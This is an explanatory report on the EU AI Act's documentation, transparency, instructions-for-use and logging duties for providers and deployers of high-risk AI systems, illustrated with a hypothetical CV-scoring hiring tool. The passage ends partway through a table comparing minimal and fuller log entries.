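# Transparency and auditability of high-risk AI systems: the duties of developers and deployers

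## What an AI audit is and whom the AI Act binds

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The law sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates. It bans a few practices, leaves most systems largely alone, and sets its strictest requirements for the high-risk systems in between. Companies that develop high-risk systems must document them, build in automatic record-keeping, explain them to the organisations that use them, and keep monitoring their performance. The organisations that use these systems also have duties. If these duties work as intended, someone other than the developer can check a system and get its faults corrected.

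The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in *AI Act*, its public overview of the law, that such rules are needed because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in hiring.

Suppose an employer receives several hundred applications for a job. It uses a tool bought from a software company to score and rank the applicants based on their written answers. A recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview. An applicant who hears nothing back does not know her score. The recruiter knows the score but perhaps not how the tool arrived at it. The software company knows how its tool works but not whom the employer turned away. Checking whether the tool treats applicants fairly would therefore require evidence from both the employer and the software company.

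### Audit, auditability, transparency and explainability

An audit is a structured, evidence-based check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria. Without criteria, there is no basis for judging a test result. For the hiring tool, they might come from the law against sex discrimination, an accuracy figure that the software company promised in the contract, or the AI Act itself. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also makes independence part of the definition. That is stricter than common usage and stricter than the rest of the chapter, which counts a company's checks on itself as internal audits. The AI Act does not settle whether an audit must be independent, because "audit" is not among the roughly seventy terms defined in Article 3.

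Auditability means the properties of a system and its records that make an audit possible. These include stored inputs and outputs, a history of the system's versions, documents on its training data, and a way for the auditor to access all of this. One system can therefore be more auditable for some people than for others. For example, the software company's engineers may be able to reconstruct every score even though the rejected applicant can reconstruct none.

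Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, its data, how it reaches decisions and where people use it. Explainability is narrower and concerns whether people can understand how the system arrives at its outputs. Official usage blurs the two. Recital 27 of the Act, which *Transparency Obligations* quotes, puts explainability under transparency, along with traceability and several duties to inform people. Traceability means that someone has documented the data and the steps behind an output well enough for others to retrace them. The guidelines of the research project PANELFIT treat it as an aid to both auditing and explanation, and auditors need it more than any other part of transparency.

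A system can be explainable and still unauditable. Suppose the hiring tool simply adds up points for years of experience, a relevant degree and certain words in the answers. The recruiter can explain any score in a minute. But the tool overwrites its scores whenever a new vacancy opens, and the software company sometimes changes the points without keeping the old settings. If an applicant complains a year later that the tool marked down people with career breaks, nobody can establish her score, the settings that produced it, or how other applicants with career breaks scored.

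An opaque tool can still be auditable. It might be a large neural network whose individual scores nobody can explain, while the two companies have kept every application, score and version. An auditor could then compare how often men and women got to the interview, or rerun old applications with one detail changed, and reach a finding without understanding the mechanism. Verma and colleagues therefore define auditability without requiring a system to be transparent or explainable, although they consider both helpful. Transparency and explainability do help, because an auditor who finds a gap between two groups but cannot explain it will have trouble saying what the company should change.

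### Internal and external audits

In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine its systems. They can usually see the source code and training data, and they can stop a product before its release. According to Verma and colleagues, however, outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, and companies rarely publish the results. In an external audit, outsiders such as an audit firm, academic researchers, a public authority or a campaign group examine the systems. If they do so after a system is in use, some of the harm may have spread before anyone orders a remedy.

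The chapter also describes external audit reports as objective, which seems too generous as a general rule. An outside firm may depend on the audited company for its fee and its access to evidence, and an outsider with no such ties may see very little.

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check before a system goes on the market that it meets the Act's requirements. For most uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the developer carries out this check itself. Verma and colleagues go further than the legal text. They write that the Act requires developers to set up an internal audit, which it does not, and they describe notified bodies (independent organisations officially designated to assess products) as evaluating high-risk systems across employment, education and other fields.

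Once a system is in use, the Act does not generally require anyone to commission an independent audit of it, so the hiring tool's developer and the employer need not hire an auditor. The Digital Services Act does require the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act, makes those audits part of the starting point for assessing AI systems inside such platforms. It also allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the AI Act, to appoint external auditors for the systems it supervises.

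### Providers and deployers

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider, or developer in everyday language, is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter acts for the employer and has no separate role. The applicant, whom the recitals would call an affected person, has no separate role either.

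A company's role depends on what it does, and one company can be both provider and deployer. An employer is both if it has a contractor build a scoring tool and then runs it under its own name. A company outside the EU that sells its tool in the EU is a provider like any other. Importers and distributors have lesser duties. The Act calls all these parties "operators".

### Which systems are high-risk

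Under *Article 6* of the Act, a system becomes high-risk either through product law or through its use.

The product route applies when an AI system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. One example from the Commission's overview is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous. The legislators also took machinery largely out of the Act. AI in machines will instead follow the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law, and these must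 apply by August 2028.

The other route runs through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, such as credit and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches a listed use. For employment, one such use is recruitment or selection, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

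In this report, "critical AI system" means a high-risk system, though the Act has no category by that name. One group of high-risk systems is critical infrastructure, which covers systems in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

A system does not count as high-risk under Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm because its task is limited. Article 6 allows four kinds of task: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a human has already finished, detecting patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing the human assessment, and preparing for an assessment that someone else makes. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things about them. A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning before it markets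 the system, register the system, and give the reasoning to authorities on request.

The scope of these exceptions is partly a matter of interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a case very close to the hiring example, in which a tool scores applicants' written or spoken answers and produces a ranking that determines who gets an interview. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk and finds that no exception applies. By contrast, a tool that only drafts a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already fixed is not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the tool devises the qualifications itself, it is high-risk.

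The Commission also considers that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so cannot by itself take the system out of the high-risk class. Adding a button for the recruiter to approve each ranking would therefore not be enough to change the system's classification. The Commission published these guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026, and they do not yet bind anyone's interpretation of the law. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

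Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, as shown by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A general chatbot whose provider never offered it for recruitment is not high-risk merely because it could sort CVs. But under Article 25, an employer that gives such a system a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's role and duties.

### How the duties fit together

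Before the employer uses the tool, the software company must design it to record events automatically while it runs and compile technical documentation showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The company must also supply instructions for use that explain what the tool can do and where it is likely to fail. In *Recital 72* of the Act, the European Union presents this as an answer to the opacity of some AI systems, because deployers should be able to understand how a system works before they rely on it.

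The employer must then follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the logs under its control and tell the software company about problems. The software company must collect and analyse information about how the tool works in use for as long as it is on the market. National market surveillance authorities, which supervise systems on sale and in use, can inspect the records and order corrections. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce equality law, can obtain documents through these authorities when their work requires it.

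Each step depends on the one before. The employer cannot keep logs that the tool does not generate, and an authority cannot check the tool's behaviour against a specification that nobody wrote down. The arrangement resembles product safety law more than financial auditing, in which an outside auditor checks the accounts every year whether or not anyone suspects a fault. Here the companies produce the evidence as they go along, and an outsider may examine it much later or never. Any such examination therefore depends heavily on what the software company chose to record before anyone complained.

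These duties are separate from those in Article 50, which have applied since August 2026 and require companies, for example, to disclose chatbots and deepfakes to the public.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of sixteen and twelve months (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The duties for the hiring tool begin in December 2027, but a tool already on the market by then comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

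The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date. That is hard to reconcile with the regulation's own date, or with *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), in which the news site EUbusiness reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

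In the amendment's recitals, the legislators justify the delay mainly on the grounds that technical standards, other guidance and the national authorities that should supervise the Act were not ready on time. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without such a standard, the software company has to work out for itself what the Act's general wording means for a hiring tool, and an authority may later disagree.

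The European Parliament briefing reports that the standards were late. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on classification, which Article 6 required by 2 February 2026. The draft appeared more than three months after that date.

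The case for the delay is that companies would otherwise have paid heavily to meet requirements that were still unsettled, and that authorities in different countries might have applied them differently. Banks, whose credit scoring falls under Annex III, welcomed the postponement, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

Critics have attacked the delay for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment did not change this. She considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups, by contrast, were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. Employers must still follow equality and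 data protection law when they assess job applicants, but for sixteen more months the AI Act will not require anyone to make or keep the records that could show whether a scoring tool broke those laws.

The delay in standards is a strong reason to postpone requirements with technical content, such as how accurate or robust a system must be, but a weaker reason to postpone simple ones. An employer does not need a European standard to keep the logs its tool already produces, yet the legislators postponed both kinds of duty together. They also set new dates that do not depend on when the standards are ready. If the remaining standards are late again, providers will face much the same uncertainty in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026, unless the legislators postpone the duties a second time.

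## What developers must document and disclose

The software company behind the hiring tool must compile technical documentation for the authorities and write instructions for use for the employer. It must also put the instructions in a public EU database when it registers the tool, so a rejected applicant could read them. The Act gives neither the applicant nor the employer a right to see the technical documentation. An auditor hired by the employer therefore starts with only the instructions, unless the contract with the software company provides for more.

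### The technical documentation

Article 11 requires the company to complete this file before it markets the tool and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents. Most items give an auditor information that would otherwise have to come from the tool's engineers, some of whom may have left by the time of the audit.

| What the file must contain | What an auditor can find out from it |
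|---|---|
| Intended purpose, current version and its relation to earlier versions | Does the employer use the tool for its intended purpose, and in the version that the company tested? |
| General logic, main design choices with the reasons for them, and what the system optimises for | What does a high score stand for, and whom did the company expect it might disadvantage? |
| Training data: origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Could the data have carried an old bias into the scores? |
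| Test methods, metrics and test data, with dated and signed reports | Did the company test on people like this employer's applicants, and what did it find? |
| Known limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Did the company know of the fault before anyone complained? |
| Changes planned in advance and changes made since | What changed between the version that the company assessed and the one that scored this applicant? |
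| Risk management and the plan for post-market monitoring | Should the company's own checks have caught the problem? |

Code does not show why a developer made a design choice. Suppose the company trained its tool to imitate the ratings that experienced recruiters gave to past applicants. An outsider with enough access could discover this, but could not learn from the code whether the company considered that those recruiters might have marked people down for career breaks. Annex IV requires a record of such assumptions, including those about the people the tool will assess.

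A company that intends to retrain its tool every quarter can describe the retraining in advance in the entry on planned changes. Changes within that description do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. An auditor can compare the actual retraining with the description.

The company writes all of this documentation itself. For a hiring tool, no outsider has to read it before the tool goes on sale, and a signed test report proves only that someone ran a test, which may have been a poor one. Annex IV helps a little by requiring the company to explain why its performance metrics suit the system.

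### Quality management and ten-year retention

While the technical documentation describes one tool, the quality management system required by Article 17 covers how the company works. It must include written policies, procedures and instructions on thirteen matters, among them design control, testing, data management, the handling of modifications, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. An auditor can use these to examine whether a fault was an isolated mistake or one the company's procedures would allow again. If the company changed the tool's settings without keeping the old ones, for example, the auditor can check whether a procedure for modifications existed, whether the engineers followed it and which manager was responsible. A company with good procedures can still produce a bad tool, so compliance with Article 17 is weak evidence of how fairly the tool scores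 people.

Article 18 requires the company to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and its declaration that the tool complies for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An auditor can therefore still establish, years after a decision, what the company claimed and knew at the time. Article 18 does not cover the logs, which have a separate, much shorter retention period, or the training data, of which the company must keep only a description. The Act does not specify how to count the ten years for software that a company updates every month.

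### What the Digital Omnibus simplified for smaller firms

The original Act let small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees, supply the Annex IV information in a simplified way. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union extended this option to small mid-cap enterprises, which have fewer than 750. The Commission must draw up a form for this purpose, which firms that choose the option must use and notified bodies must accept.

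Under Article 17, quality management should now be proportionate to the provider's size, particularly for small and mid-cap firms. Small and medium-sized enterprises may also meet some parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest companies. Firms with partner or linked enterprises cannot use this option, which excludes most subsidiaries of large groups.

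The legislators presented these changes as a reduction in paperwork, and they kept a clause requiring every provider to respect the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. A shorter file could be easier to audit, but a form that replaced the reasons for design choices with tick boxes would remove the information that is hardest to get elsewhere. A company's size is also a poor guide to how many people its software affects, since a firm of forty people can sell a tool that ranks hundreds of thousands of applicants.

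### What the instructions for use must tell the employer

According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, an online edition of the provision as amended, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to understand what the output means and use it properly. They must also supply instructions with information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear".

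The instructions must state the level of accuracy that the company found in testing and that the employer can expect, along with the metric used. "94% accurate" alone would not be enough, because for a hiring tool it could mean agreement with recruiters' ratings, agreement with their final decisions, or success in predicting job performance. The company must do the same for robustness and cybersecurity, and must describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change these levels. For example, if the tool scores short answers less reliably, the company must disclose that in the instructions.

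The instructions must also cover known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a recruiter with four hundred applications will be tempted to reject everyone below a certain score without reading their answers, so the company should warn of the risks of doing so.

Developers must include performance for particular groups of people in the instructions only "when appropriate". Annex IV, which covers the technical documentation, doesn't attach that condition to this item, though all its contents apply only as relevant to the system. An authority could therefore find separate accuracy figures for older applicants in the technical documentation while the employer's instructions contain only an average. An employer that must obey equality law has good reason to ask for the separate figures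 before it buys the system.

To produce such figures, the company must know which test applicants belong to which group. Data on sex and age raise few special difficulties, but data protection law gives extra protection to data on ethnic origin, religion or health. Under Article 4a, which the European Union inserted through the Digital Omnibus to replace an earlier provision, a provider may use these data to detect and correct bias if that is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The provider must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. Deletion protects the people concerned, but an auditor may later find the test report and be unable to repeat the test.

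The instructions must describe the measures that let people oversee the system, including technical features that help them interpret its output. In the hiring tool, these might be a display of the passages that most affected a score and a way for the recruiter to override the score. The company must also state any planned changes to the tool, the computing resources it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates.

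The last item on the list requires the instructions to describe, "where relevant", how the employer can collect, store and interpret logs. This matters for an audit because an employer that does not know where the tool writes its records, or what the fields mean, may lose the records or keep files that nobody can read.

In Recital 72, the European Union adds that instructions should include examples where appropriate, such as examples of the tool's limits and of uses the company rules out. The instructions should be in a language, determined by the member state concerned, that the intended customers easily understand.

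### When is the hiring tool "sufficiently transparent"?

Suppose the tool shows the recruiter a score from 0 to 100, and the instructions list its accuracy as 94% and advise her to use her professional judgement. She cannot tell whether 71 is really better than 68, what the 94% refers to or when she should distrust the score. This version should fail because she cannot interpret the output.

Now suppose the developer explains in the instructions that the score estimates how an experienced recruiter would rate the answers. In tests, the score was within five points of the recruiters' rating for four out of five applicants, so a difference of two or three points should not decide who gets an interview. Agreement was lower for answers under fifty words and for people writing in a second language, and the developer gives the figures for both. The developer also tells employers not to reject anyone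 on the score alone. The tool marks the passages that raised or lowered the score most, and the employer can export every score with the version of the tool that produced it. These instructions would probably meet the disclosure requirement, because a recruiter can understand what the score means and how far to rely on it without knowing how the tool works internally.

One unclear point is whether the recruiting tool must explain individual scores at all. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A company whose tool has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. An authority could answer that a recruiter who sees only a number cannot use it appropriately, so the design duty requires some explanation. The wording supports either reading, but the authority's seems stronger for a tool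 that decides who gets an interview, because the recruiter is supposed to notice when a particular score is wrong.

The standard also depends on the reader. Recital 72 refers to the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers, so instructions that suffice for a bank with its own data scientists may be inadequate for a hotel with one personnel manager. A company that sells to both presumably has to write for the hotel. The instructions must also be both complete and concise, but each added warning makes the personnel manager less likely to read any of them.

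Article 13 sets no minimum for how well the tool must perform. The company could disclose that its scores are nearly worthless for people writing in a second language and still meet the duty to inform, although it might then breach other articles on accuracy and data quality. The word "foreseeable" also creates a difficulty, because a company that tests little will know of few risks. Its ignorance is no excuse, but the authority then has to show what a careful company would have foreseen.

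### When the tool runs on another company's model

Many companies build their products on another company's general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Suppose the hiring tool sends each applicant's answers to such a model with an instruction to grade them. The software company is still the provider of the hiring tool and responsible for all of it, but it may never have seen the model's training data. It needs help from the model's developer to complete its technical documentation.

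Article 53, in force for new models since August 2025, gives it some. The model's developer must supply companies that build on the model with the information in Annex XII:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable-use policy
- the release date, means of distribution and licence
- the architecture, number of parameters, and format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
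- the technical means needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated them

Annex XI contains a longer list of information, which the model's developer has to give only to the AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. The list includes the reasons for the main design choices, what the model optimises for, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and how it checks the data for bias. Annex IV requires the software company to document much the same things about the hiring tool, so the company has to account for matters that the model's developer may lawfully withhold from it.

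Annex XII sets only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the information to give the software company a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to meet its own obligations, so the company could ask for more, such as bias test results. The same sentence protects trade secrets, and the Act does not specify which prevails when the company's need for information conflicts with that protection. Developers of most open-source models do not have to provide these documents, on the theory that anyone can inspect what they have published.

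Article 25(4) is supposed to fill the remaining gap by contract. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. For the hiring tool, a useful agreement would require advance notice of changes to the model. Otherwise the developer might replace the model without warning, and the software company's test reports would describe a model no longer in use. The Digital Omnibus expressly named AI models among the things the duty covers. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is not clear how a company that merely posts a model for download should make agreements with everyone who uses it.

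When an employer turns an ordinary chatbot into a hiring tool and so becomes a provider, Article 25(2) requires the chatbot's original provider to cooperate with the employer. The European Union made this duty more specific in 2026. Where relevant, it includes documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. It seems fair that a company need not support a use it has forbidden, but one sentence in the terms of use may be enough to forbid it. An employer that ignores that sentence takes on all of a provider's duties without the evidence the original provider would otherwise have to supply.

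Since the Omnibus, a breach of either paragraph of Article 25 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and mid-cap firms. For hiring tools, these duties begin in December 2027, along with the other duties.

### Where the duties are hard to meet: language models in recruitment

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), by researchers from three universities in Pisa and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, works through the documentation duties for a system much like this one. In that system, another company's language model reads CVs and job descriptions, scores the applicants and helps produce a shortlist, and a recruiter then decides. The paper divides Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and sets between one and 22 questions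 for each, 488 in total, which a provider's developers and compliance staff should answer with evidence.

The company can answer many of the questions, though doing so is laborious. It can state which languages the tool supports, how it checked translations and whether its test data resemble real applications. Other questions concern parts of the system it cannot see. One, on Annex IV, is whether the provider has "visibility on the whole computation process", including the parts that third-party components perform. The company would have to answer no if it relies on a closed model, which it can use but not inspect.

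The study gives examples of the evidence available for closed and open models. A company that scores CVs with a closed model can document which features the score depends on by keeping its prompts and running ablation tests, in which it removes one item from a CV and observes how the score changes. With an open model, it can also analyse the model's internal workings. A company using a closed model has to rely partly on the model card, a summary written by the model's developer, to explain how the model produces the score.

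Punzi and colleagues divide open and closed models too sharply in places. They list benchmark results and tests for faults after a model update as evidence specific to open models, but a company can also run both on a closed model by sending it the test cases. The company cannot examine a closed model's training data or internal calculations, and it may not know when the model has changed unless the developer has promised to tell it. Open models also have limits, as the study acknowledges, since a company can have every parameter of a large network and still be unable to explain a score. Older tools that compare weighted keywords are easier to document, but they miss applicants who describe the right experience in different words.

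According to the paper, the existing instruments will probably not close the gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a standard documentation form, but signing the code is voluntary, and the form still mostly separates what authorities receive from what other companies receive. The AI Office may recommend model terms for the agreements under Article 25(4), but it had not published any when the paper was written. Other bodies have published contract clauses, including a set for public procurement drafted with the Commission's support. But a small software company that wants the bank's terms from one of the largest model developers has little power to insist. The threat of fines may help the company, because the developer now also takes a risk if it refuses an agreement.

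The study is an analysis of legal texts, checked against the experience of one bank. The researchers have not yet tried their questions on a system in use, so they do not know how many a typical provider would fail to answer, or how often a missing answer would hide a fault. The number 488 also reflects how finely they chose to divide the law, but their central point, that the Act makes the software company responsible for evidence that another company holds, does not depend on that number.

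### The state of the harmonised standards

A provider could settle some of these doubts by following harmonised standards, but so far there is only one. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October. The citation gives the standard its legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it.

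EN 18286 gives the software company behind the hiring tool a framework for meeting Article 17, covering governance, control over the system's life cycle and documentation. If the company followed it, an authority would presume that its quality management complies, but not that the scores are accurate, that the instructions are clear or that the technical documentation satisfies Annex IV. The standard therefore changes less for the hiring tool than CEN-CENELEC claims in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which says that it "changes everything".

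The standards relevant to those points were unfinished. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed draft standards that included risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, data sets and conformity assessment. None had been published by 21 October, according to the European Parliament. The draft on transparency, prEN 18229-2, matters most for Article 13, since it could give "sufficiently transparent" a technical meaning. ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard that classifies information about AI systems, has been available since 2025. A company can use it to organise its documents, but gains no presumption of compliance by doing so.

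There are no draft standards for general-purpose models. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not yet requested any and points developers to the code of practice instead, which does not provide a presumption of conformity.

The way the standards are developed has also become an issue. Private organisations write them, and their choices will largely determine what the Act's general wording requires in practice. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

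If no transparency standard is ready by December 2027, the software company must describe in its technical documentation the solutions it adopted instead. An auditor could check the hiring tool against that description, but would also have to judge whether the company had set itself a high enough standard.

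## What a log must record

The technical documentation describes the hiring tool in general. To find out what the tool did with a particular applicant, an auditor needs the log, the record of events that the tool makes automatically while it runs. Article 12 of the AI Act sets out what the tool must be able to record, and Articles 19 and 26(6) set out how long the software company and the employer must keep the records.

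### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The system must record events itself, so a recruiter's own notes would not count. "Lifetime" refers to the system, not to each entry. The system must still be able to record events in its eighth year of use, but nobody has to keep its first-year entries that long.

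Paragraph 1 concerns what the tool can do, so on a literal reading a tool would still comply if the employer switched its logging off. The duties to keep logs cover only logs that exist. The software company can close this gap by offering no off switch, or by stating in the instructions for use, which employers must follow, that logging must stay on.

Paragraph 2 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The tool must be able to record events relevant for:

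- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification (for instance, scores that suddenly drop for everyone who applies by phone, or the installation of a new model)
- the provider's post-market monitoring (for instance, how the spread of scores shifts from month to month)
- the deployer's own monitoring (for instance, how often recruiters override a score)

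The listed purposes do not include helping a rejected applicant challenge a decision. Discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, so the log must cover events that point to it. But the software company could try to serve every listed purpose with monthly averages, error counts and update dates, without keeping records of individual applicants. That should not be enough for a tool that decides who gets an interview, because nobody could use such data to check a suspicious score, but the word "appropriate" leaves room to argue that it is.

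Only paragraph 3 lists specific items to log, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The log must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because this minimum leaves out searches without a match, an auditor could count the wrong matches but not the people the system missed.

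Some compliance websites overstate what Article 12 requires. *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)*, an online guide, presents items from the biometric list as mandatory for all high-risk systems. It also includes the system's configuration at the time, which Article 12 does not list for any system. Recording the configuration is good practice, but an auditor who objected to its absence from a hiring tool's log would have to rely on the general purposes in paragraph 2.

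### How long the companies must keep logs

The software company under Article 19 and the employer under Article 26(6) (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*) must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not change the employer's rule. Financial institutions subject to governance rules under financial services law keep their logs with the documentation required by that law.

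Six months is therefore a minimum, and the appropriate period may be longer. For a hiring tool, it should at least cover the time that national law gives a rejected applicant to bring a claim. The Act does not specify when the six months begin, but the sensible reading is that they run separately for each log entry, from the day the tool makes it. The technical documentation stays on file for ten years, so three years after a rejection an auditor may have a full description of the tool but no record of how it handled the application.

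Control of the logs depends on where the tool runs. The logs are probably on the software company's servers if the employer uses the tool through a website, and probably on the employer's if the employer has installed it. INNOQ's *Article 19*, a software consultancy's online copy of the provision, presents a narrower version as the legal text, requiring the provider's control to come from a contract with the deployer or from the law. The enacted article has no such condition, so actual control is enough.

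When the hiring tool sends applicants' answers to another company's language model, that company may hold useful records, such as the exact version of the model that replied. Articles 19 and 26(6) do not cover those records, because the model's developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring tool. The software company has to arrange access to them by contract or log the details itself.

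### What the logging standards add

Two draft standards give more detail than Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is its European counterpart. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international committee supplies the technical foundation, while the European standard links it to the Act and contains the annex needed for a presumption of compliance.

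Neither was final when Smith wrote in June. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute, lists the European version at the same stage. The ballot on prEN 18229-1 opened on 28 May and ran for twelve weeks, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026). The draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for hiring tools begin. The Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

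ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, lists what a log entry may contain, namely a timestamp, the component or person that produced the entry, a code for the type of event, the data themselves and a level of severity. It sorts the triggers for logging into three groups. Some arise in ordinary operation, such as a user's request, a software error or an unusual input. Others come from automated monitoring, such as the detection of unwanted bias or model drift, a gradual change in how well a model fits its data. The rest come from human oversight. An annex gives developers an optional example of an information model, which is a scheme for structuring log data.

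Its documentation requirement may be the most useful one for an auditor. The developer must explain and justify its criteria for choosing which events to log, any limits it set for privacy, and the accuracy of its timestamps. The developer must also specify how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. An auditor who finds no record of an event can then tell whether the developer left it out on purpose. According to the introduction, though, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

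The European draft requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log. It also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. For example, if the hiring tool should pass every low score to a recruiter and one never reaches her, the tool can log that omission.

For the purposes of Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a modest aim, because a hiring tool can meet both conditions and still score an applicant unfairly. The draft is stricter about retention. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Missing out on a job may well be irreversible, and an applicant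 may learn only years later that others like her were also rejected.

### Two log entries for one rejected applicant

Suppose the tool scores application 48213 on a Tuesday morning in March 2028, and the employer rejects the applicant the same day. A minimal entry with the parts that ISO/IEC describes might look like this:

`2028-03-14T09:26:41+01:00 | scoring-01 | score produced | application 48213 | normal`

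A fuller record would combine the scoring with the recruiter's later review. These are separate events, so the tool has to link them through the application number.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time and source | 2028-03-14T09:26:41+01:00, scoring-01 |
| Event | score produced |
| Vacancy and application | V-317, 48213 |
| Input reference | stored answers, file 48213-A |
| Model version | 4.2.1 |
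| Score | 61 out of 100 |
| Threshold for an interview | 65 |
| Reviewer | recruiter R-07, application open from 11:02:10 to 11:02:19 |
| Override | none |
| Outcome | rejected |

The two entries differ greatly in what an auditor can learn from them.

| Audit question | Minimal entry | Fuller entry |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool score this application, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it the version that the company assessed? | Only with a separate record of updates | Yes, by comparison with the technical documentation |
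| Can the auditor reproduce the score? | No | Yes, if the answers and the old version still exist and the tool gives consistent scores |
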